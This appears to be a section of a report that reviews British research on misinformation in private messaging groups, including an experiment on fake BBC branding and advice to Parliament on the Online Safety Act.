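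It could also have failed. Chadwick found that people in larger groups may come to see the rules as somebody else's responsibility, which he calls a delegation effect. Thirty parents might all have waited for the group's administrator to step in, but the administrator has to face the same people at the school gate. Chadwick said in Nieman Lab's *Conflict avoidance keeps people from calling out misinformation in messaging groups* (2022) that conflict avoidance would also discourage administrators of family and friendship groups from deleting false posts. A stricter rule banning all health claims would be easier to apply but would exclude the doctor's advice along with the rumour.

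The interviews show that people make such rules and believe they help, but not that the rules reduce misinformation. The researchers did not compare similar groups with and without rules, or count false messages before and after a group adopted one. Careful people may be more likely to make rules, in which case their chats would contain fewer falsehoods even without them. The interviewees were also not a representative sample, so the figure of 33 out of 102 does not mean that a third of British users have group rules.

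Chadwick makes the suitably modest suggestion that fact-checkers, news organisations, platforms and educators "might further explore" encouraging the use of rules. A school could usefully test this by offering a suggested rule to half of its new parents' groups, chosen at random, and asking all the parents a term later what they had seen and whether anyone had challenged it.

### When the source itself is fake

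A rule that asks for a link, like most advice to "check the source", assumes that a message comes from the organisation it names. In 2018 a video that appeared to show BBC News reporting the start of a nuclear war spread on WhatsApp. A company had made it as a fictional drama to test how its clients would react to a disaster, but the copies that spread lacked its disclaimer. The BBC had to issue a denial, and the clip circulated again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

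Vaccari and colleagues tested how much BBC News branding helps a false message. In May and June 2023 they showed 2,580 British WhatsApp users a mock-up of a message about climate change or voter identification. Half the versions were true and half false, and the researchers added a BBC News logo, web address and link to half of each. One false message predicted that a natural solar cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century, while the accurate version put the figure at 0.1 to 0.2°C. Participants then rated the message's accuracy and their likely responses from 0 to 4, with 2 on the accuracy scale meaning "I am not sure".

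| Message | Believed it | Would stay silent | Would ask the sender for more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, credited to BBC News | 2.01 | 2.32 | 1.49 |
| False, credited to BBC News | 1.89 | 2.23 | 1.61 |
| True, no source | 1.84 | 2.17 | 1.79 |
| False, no source | 1.65 | 2.08 | 1.78 |

The BBC's name made people more inclined to believe a message and less inclined to question the sender. People believed a false message with the BBC's name on it about as much as a true message without a source. The effects were small, explaining 1% or less of the variation in any answer, and the average participant was close to "not sure" in every group. BBC branding had no clear effect on whether people said they would look the claim up online.

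Vaccari and colleagues slightly overstate their finding when they write that the BBC's name "disrupted" people's ability to tell true messages from false ones. They had predicted that the name would raise belief in false messages more than in true ones, but found no evidence of this. It raised belief in both, and participants were poor at telling them apart even when no source was given.

In the experiment, people were about as likely to stay silent after a false message as after a true one. This fits the conflict avoidance described in the interviews, although most messages don't call for a reply. Vaccari and colleagues also varied the size of the imagined chat and whether the sender was a relative, a friend or an acquaintance. This could have tested whether people hold back more in large groups or with close family, but they left this analysis out of the article for lack of space.

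Vaccari and colleagues warn that campaigns telling people to check sources, and lists of trusted news outlets, may be ineffective or even counterproductive if people cannot recognise a false attribution. The advice needs to be more specific. A logo in a chat does not prove that the BBC published a story, so readers should open the BBC's own website or app and search for the story there. Bella's rule would likewise need to require that somebody open the link. These checks take more effort than glancing at a logo, and the experiment did not test whether people would do them.

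### Who should carry the burden

Labels, group rules and source checks all require work from ordinary users, and they don't stop the people who produce false stories for money or political advantage. Even people who already challenge false posts find the work tiring. *User experiences and needs when responding to misinformation on social media* found that they wanted software to reduce the time and effort involved and to suggest replies that suited their relationship with the other person. Someone like Bella, who would rather not reply at all, has more reason to want such help.

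The objection is only partly fair to Chadwick's team. The principles on wording, friction and publicity are for Meta to carry out, and the 2024 update says platforms should put public safety ahead of their wish to avoid bad associations. Vaccari and colleagues also want platforms to penalise false attribution, and they want policymakers to protect news organisations from misuse of their names.

The objection is much stronger for organised deception. A campaign can avoid the forwarding labels by pasting its text into a new message, and it can copy a trusted website to satisfy anyone who asks for a link. In September 2024 the US government seized domains that Russian agencies had used for clones of Western news sites, including the BBC's. The members of a family chat could not have done that, and the government did not need to break encryption to do it. Much of the false material in private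 chats starts on public websites and social media, where platforms can still remove it and investigators can look for its makers. Group rules and better labels are worth trying against rumours that people pass on in good faith, but they are a poor defence against professional forgers.

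## Advice to government and Parliament on regulating platforms

Stopping professional forgers is a job for platforms and governments. Since 2019, when the government published its first plan for what became the Online Safety Act, Chadwick and his colleagues have commented on how Britain should regulate platforms. Vaccari gave evidence to Parliament, while Chadwick wrote articles for the public and attended a government roundtable. Their advice sometimes differed, most of all on whether platforms should take false posts down or only stop promoting them.

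### The White Paper of 2019

The UK government said in its April 2019 *Online Harms White Paper* that it wanted Britain to be the safest place in the world to go online. It proposed giving platforms a legal duty of care towards their users, which would cover disinformation among other harms.

Chadwick responded within the month with an article on Medium subtitled "Tensions and Omissions", so he evidently thought the plan incomplete. But Chadwick (2019), in *The Online Harms White Paper*, a brief announcement on his website, does not list the tensions or omissions, so readers cannot use it to check them against the Act that followed.

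The government soon became less sure about regulating disinformation. In its February 2020 response to the public consultation on the White Paper, it mentioned disinformation only to note that some civil society groups feared for free expression if the law covered it.

### Vaccari's evidence to the House of Lords

On 29 October 2019, Vaccari appeared before the House of Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies. His most specific proposal was a "data tax", a law requiring platforms to share data as a condition of operating in a country. Companies would hand over some of their data, as they do some of their profits, and researchers at trusted academic institutions would study it for the public good. Vaccari had concluded that platforms would never share enough voluntarily. He belonged to Social Science One, a project meant to let academics study Facebook's data without compromising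 users' privacy, and he told the peers that after a year and a half its members had "limited access to limited data".

Such data would fill a gap in O3C's work, which relies on what people report about themselves. Researchers could use platform records to see what users did before and after a friend corrected them.

Vaccari also urged caution, saying that any regulation would affect free speech and that nobody yet knew how large most of the supposed harms were or how many people they affected. He wanted answers before Parliament regulated. This order is reasonable, but it would give platforms an incentive to withhold data, because the less they released, the longer they could delay regulation. A compulsory data tax would remove that incentive.

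The chair asked each witness to name one thing the government could do to improve the internet's effect on public debate. Vaccari chose digital skills and literacy, for adults as well as schoolchildren. He conceded that education might not solve today's problems, but thought it could prepare the citizens of 10 or 20 years' time.

He was less careful with O3C's survey. He told the peers that 42% of people had shared misinformation and 17% had done so knowingly. Those percentages cover only people who share news, not all social media users, so peers who believed him would have thought the problem more than three times as common as the survey found.

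Vaccari said that O3C had submitted this research to the inquiry as evidence. The committee's report, *Digital Technology and the Resurrection of Trust* (2020), lists him as an oral witness but lists no written evidence from him and no submission from Chadwick or O3C.

Vaccari's testimony nevertheless influenced the report. The White Paper had suggested making platforms show people a wider range of views, to counter "filter bubbles" in which algorithms feed users only opinions they already hold. Vaccari had found in surveys across nine countries that social media users saw more views they disagreed with than views they agreed with. The committee cited him and Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who testified beside him, and advised the government to look at platform design instead. It also repeated his point that people who share tabloid stories are more likely to share misinformation, which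 he had found in research with Chadwick and Ben O'Loughlin.

The committee reported Vaccari's argument about data and made a similar recommendation. It said that Ofcom, the communications regulator, should be able to compel platforms to assist research in the public interest, and that researchers should get at least the access that platforms give their commercial partners. For sensitive personal information, it said platforms should build "clean rooms", controlled settings in which researchers can analyse data without taking it away.

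### Removing false posts or limiting their spread

Vaccari urged the Lords to be cautious before demanding systematic removal. He preferred to distinguish free speech from "free reach", so that people may post distasteful or false things but platforms need not help those posts go viral. The committee similarly asked platforms to stop recommending misinformation rather than stop hosting it.

In January 2022, Chadwick responded to *The Online Information Environment*, a new report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The report recommended that the law should not make platforms remove legal but harmful content, and that platforms should instead adjust their algorithms to keep it from spreading widely. In The Conversation's *Covid misinformation is a health risk*, Chadwick welcomed the report's advice on fact-checkers, private messaging and media literacy but called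 this main recommendation "too limited".

According to Chadwick, the Royal Society preferred adjusting algorithms to deleting posts because it confines a false claim to small groups and avoids a backlash among people who already distrust science. For example, someone who suspects doctors of hiding vaccine injuries may well take a deleted post as proof.

Chadwick's best argument for making platforms remove posts, rather than show them to fewer people, is that outsiders can check whether a platform has complied. A fact-checker can see whether a post claiming that a vaccine causes infertility is still there, but only the platform knows whether it has shown the post to fewer people, because its algorithms are commercial secrets on which its advertising business depends. He adds that algorithms have no influence inside WhatsApp, but removing a post early stops people from copying it into private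 chats. And many of those who come across anti-vaccine posts are worried people looking for reassurance, not committed opponents of vaccination.

The point about secrecy is weaker than it looks, because if Parliament can order platforms to remove posts, it can also order them to open their algorithms to inspection. The Lords committee had already recommended that Ofcom audit them. The point about WhatsApp is harder to answer, since an audit does nothing about a rumour already circulating in a family group.

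A more serious difficulty is deciding what is false while scientists are still finding out. The Free Speech Union, a British campaign group, later raised this objection in evidence to a House of Commons inquiry, pointing out that the World Health Organization and the British government advised healthy people against wearing masks until June 2020. A platform that strictly removed whatever contradicted official advice would have deleted posts recommending masks in May and posts attacking them in July. Chadwick would let regulators, civil society groups and fact-checkers identify harmful content, but he doesn't say how they should treat a question on which the evidence is unsettled. He also writes both of "requiring" companies to remove content and of regulators and others who would "ask" them to, so it is unclear who would make the final decision.

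Chadwick writes that there is good evidence that vaccine misinformation makes people less likely to get vaccinated, but the Free Speech Union cites studies that found little or no effect on people's decisions. Removal is easiest to defend for claims that are both dangerous and plainly refuted, such as that vaccines contain microchips. For other claims, limiting their spread does less damage than removing them if the authorities turn out to be wrong.

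### The 2024 roundtable and the article for universities

In March 2024 the government asked a roundtable that Chadwick attended whether deepfakes change how people vote and how far media literacy would help. The notes from the Government Office for Science give the group's answers rather than Chadwick's own.

The group attributed the lack of clear evidence that deepfakes change votes to the difficulty of establishing cause. Because this is a limit on what researchers can measure, the lack of evidence does not show that deepfakes have no effect. The group was more confident that public awareness of deepfakes can cause confusion and lower trust in institutions, especially the media and government. The notes cite Vaccari and Chadwick's Obama experiment and a newer study as support, but the Obama experiment tested the effect of watching a deepfake, not of knowing that deepfakes exist.

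The group supported media literacy, saying research had "proven" that it builds resilience to disinformation. The notes cite no study for this claim, though they do cite research in which fact-checks corrected people's beliefs but the effect had gone by the follow-up. The group thought that the usual questions about a message's source, content, plausibility and purpose also work for AI-generated material, and that games and lessons designed with the public show some promise. It also warned against assuming that people who believe disinformation are less media literate than others. If they are not, teaching media literacy may leave many false beliefs unchanged. The group left open how to divide responsibility between citizens, content providers and governments.

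Chadwick published his own view of the 2024 elections in December, in the article he wrote with Nick Jennings, Loughborough's vice-chancellor and a former government adviser on national security. Chadwick (2024) explains in *New Op-Ed* that they wanted to "dial down" a cycle of hype that leaves people feeling powerless. They asked universities to find out quickly when, where and how AI affects civic life, and to pass the results to regulators and public communicators before the next big year of elections.

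The British election shows why speed matters. After journalists exposed the fake asylum-seeker images, Meta removed them and the prime minister issued a statement, but polling day had arrived by the time the government had reportedly begun an investigation.

Chadwick and Jennings were fairly optimistic about regulation. They noted that most AI images in the 2024 campaigns looked like digital paintings, and credited AI companies with responding to pressure from fact-checkers, citizens and regulators by limiting what their tools would produce. They took this as evidence that "agile, well-informed regulation is achievable". The example is weaker now because image generators routinely produce convincing photographs. The companies had also made those changes largely by choice and could reverse them. The article doesn't say which limits, if any, Parliament should make compulsory.

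### What the Online Safety Act covers

The Online Safety Act applies to services on which users post and share content. Woodhouse (2026), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, says its core duties require platforms to have systems that protect everyone from illegal content and protect under-18s from content that is harmful or unsuitable for their age. The government expects the whole Act to be in operation by mid-2027.

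For adults, a false post generally matters under the Act only if it is illegal. Section 179 makes it a crime to send a message one knows is false, without reasonable excuse, intending to cause its likely audience physical harm or more than trivial psychological harm. Platforms must also take active steps against foreign interference, a separate offence that can cover covert campaigns like the one on Facebook in 2024. Both offences target people who set out to deceive, which fits Chadwick's view that policy should focus on deception. Neither covers a relative who passes on a vaccine rumour in good faith, and they probably don't cover a politician's misleading half-truth.

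Parliament did not adopt Chadwick's 2022 proposal on health misinformation. An earlier version of the bill would have made the largest platforms say how they would deal with content that is legal but harmful to adults, but ministers dropped this requirement in November 2022. The Act still requires the largest platforms to enforce their own published rules. A platform that bans false vaccine claims must therefore enforce the ban, but can choose to remove it from its rules.

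The Act applies the same rules to deepfakes posted on platforms such as Facebook as to other posts. It makes it a crime to share a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent, but it has no equivalent offence for a fake speech by a politician. How the Act applies to AI chatbots is less clear. It was built around material that users share with one another, so it may not cover a false answer that a chatbot gives to one person.

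The Act also covers private messaging. When the government announced this in December 2020, the Open Rights Group's *Online harms* warned that companies might have to intercept and scan private messages. The final Act lets Ofcom order a messaging service to use approved technology to look for child sexual abuse material, but not for false information. It does not require clearer forwarding labels or the other changes Chadwick's team wants from WhatsApp either. Meta could make those changes without reading anyone's messages, so the dispute over encryption is no reason to leave them out.

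Researchers got much less than Vaccari had asked for. The Online Safety Act required Ofcom to report on how researchers obtain data from platforms and what obstacles they face. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then let ministers require platforms to supply information for independent research into online safety, but researchers gain nothing from this until ministers write the regulations. The European Union, which Vaccari had told the peers to watch, had already passed its Digital Services Act in 2022, which gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms for studying the risks they pose to society. The Online Safety Act does not include Chadwick's proposed national repository of take-downs and other attempts to deceive.

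The law matches the Loughborough advice most closely on media literacy. The Act tells Ofcom to help people judge whether online content is reliable and authentic, and to help them reduce their own and other people's exposure to misinformation and disinformation. Including other people's exposure allows for the kind of campaign Chadwick and his colleagues favour, which teaches people how to raise a doubt with a friend. But the duty applies to Ofcom, and platforms have no matching obligation to teach their users.

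### Calls to change the Act

In summer 2024 false claims about the killer of three girls in Southport spread online, and riots followed. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry and reported in July 2025. *Online Safety, Generative AI And Misinformation* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that the MPs called the Online Safety Act "already out of date". They blamed recommendation algorithms for helping to drive the unrest, and said the Act does nothing about algorithms that amplify legal but harmful content.

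The MPs proposed that platforms should have to give less prominence to content that fact-checkers have found misleading. Vaccari and the Royal Society preferred this approach, but Chadwick considered it inadequate for vaccine misinformation. His objection about secrecy applies here too, though the MPs addressed it by also calling for algorithms to be open to public authorities. They were closer to Chadwick on platforms' business models, which he had argued are poorly suited to fighting deception. The committee likewise found that advertising rewards whatever holds attention, whether or not it is true.

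The government rejected several of the main recommendations. It declined to legislate specifically for generative AI, saying that the Act already covered AI content and services, although Ofcom had told the committee that the legal position was "not entirely clear". It agreed that advertising money was a problem but promised only to keep it "under review". In its spring 2026 response to a consultation on children's wellbeing, the committee asked the government to reconsider the 2025 report and introduce a bill.

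Opponents of a broader law argue that platforms threatened with fines will remove too much. The Free Speech Union told the same inquiry that deleting a doubtful post costs a company less than paying someone to assess it. The duties to protect children, which took effect in July 2025, provide some evidence of such overreach. Irandoost and Parry report in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation* that BBC journalists then found X had restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although it showed no bodies or injuries. X had also restricted a speech about grooming gangs that anyone could watch on Parliament's website. It lifted the restriction on the Gaza video after the BBC contacted the company.

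Those restrictions came from age checks, not rules about false information. A misinformation duty could well produce more mistakes, because a moderator can usually tell whether a video shows a corpse but may need days to find out whether a claim is true. When the moderator is wrong, demoting a post does less harm than deleting it, though its author may never learn that it was demoted.

The Act required a committee to advise Ofcom on disinformation and misinformation. In its first report, the Online Information Advisory Committee (2026) suggests that overreacting may be a greater threat than the falsehoods themselves. It favours protecting people from specific harms, such as fraud and foreign interference, over having Ofcom pursue misinformation in general, which it compares to policing people's mistakes. Chadwick similarly warned against moral panics in his Gresham lecture, but his call for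 the removal of false health claims goes further than the committee seems likely to accept.

Ministers and peers have lately concentrated on children. On 8 September, Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, set out the government's next steps for protecting them online (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). In November, the chair of a Lords inquiry into the Online Safety Act cited an Ofcom finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the new duties began (Communications and Digital Committee, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Chadwick's team has mostly studied adults who mislead one another without breaking any law, and the Act still requires platforms to do very little about this.
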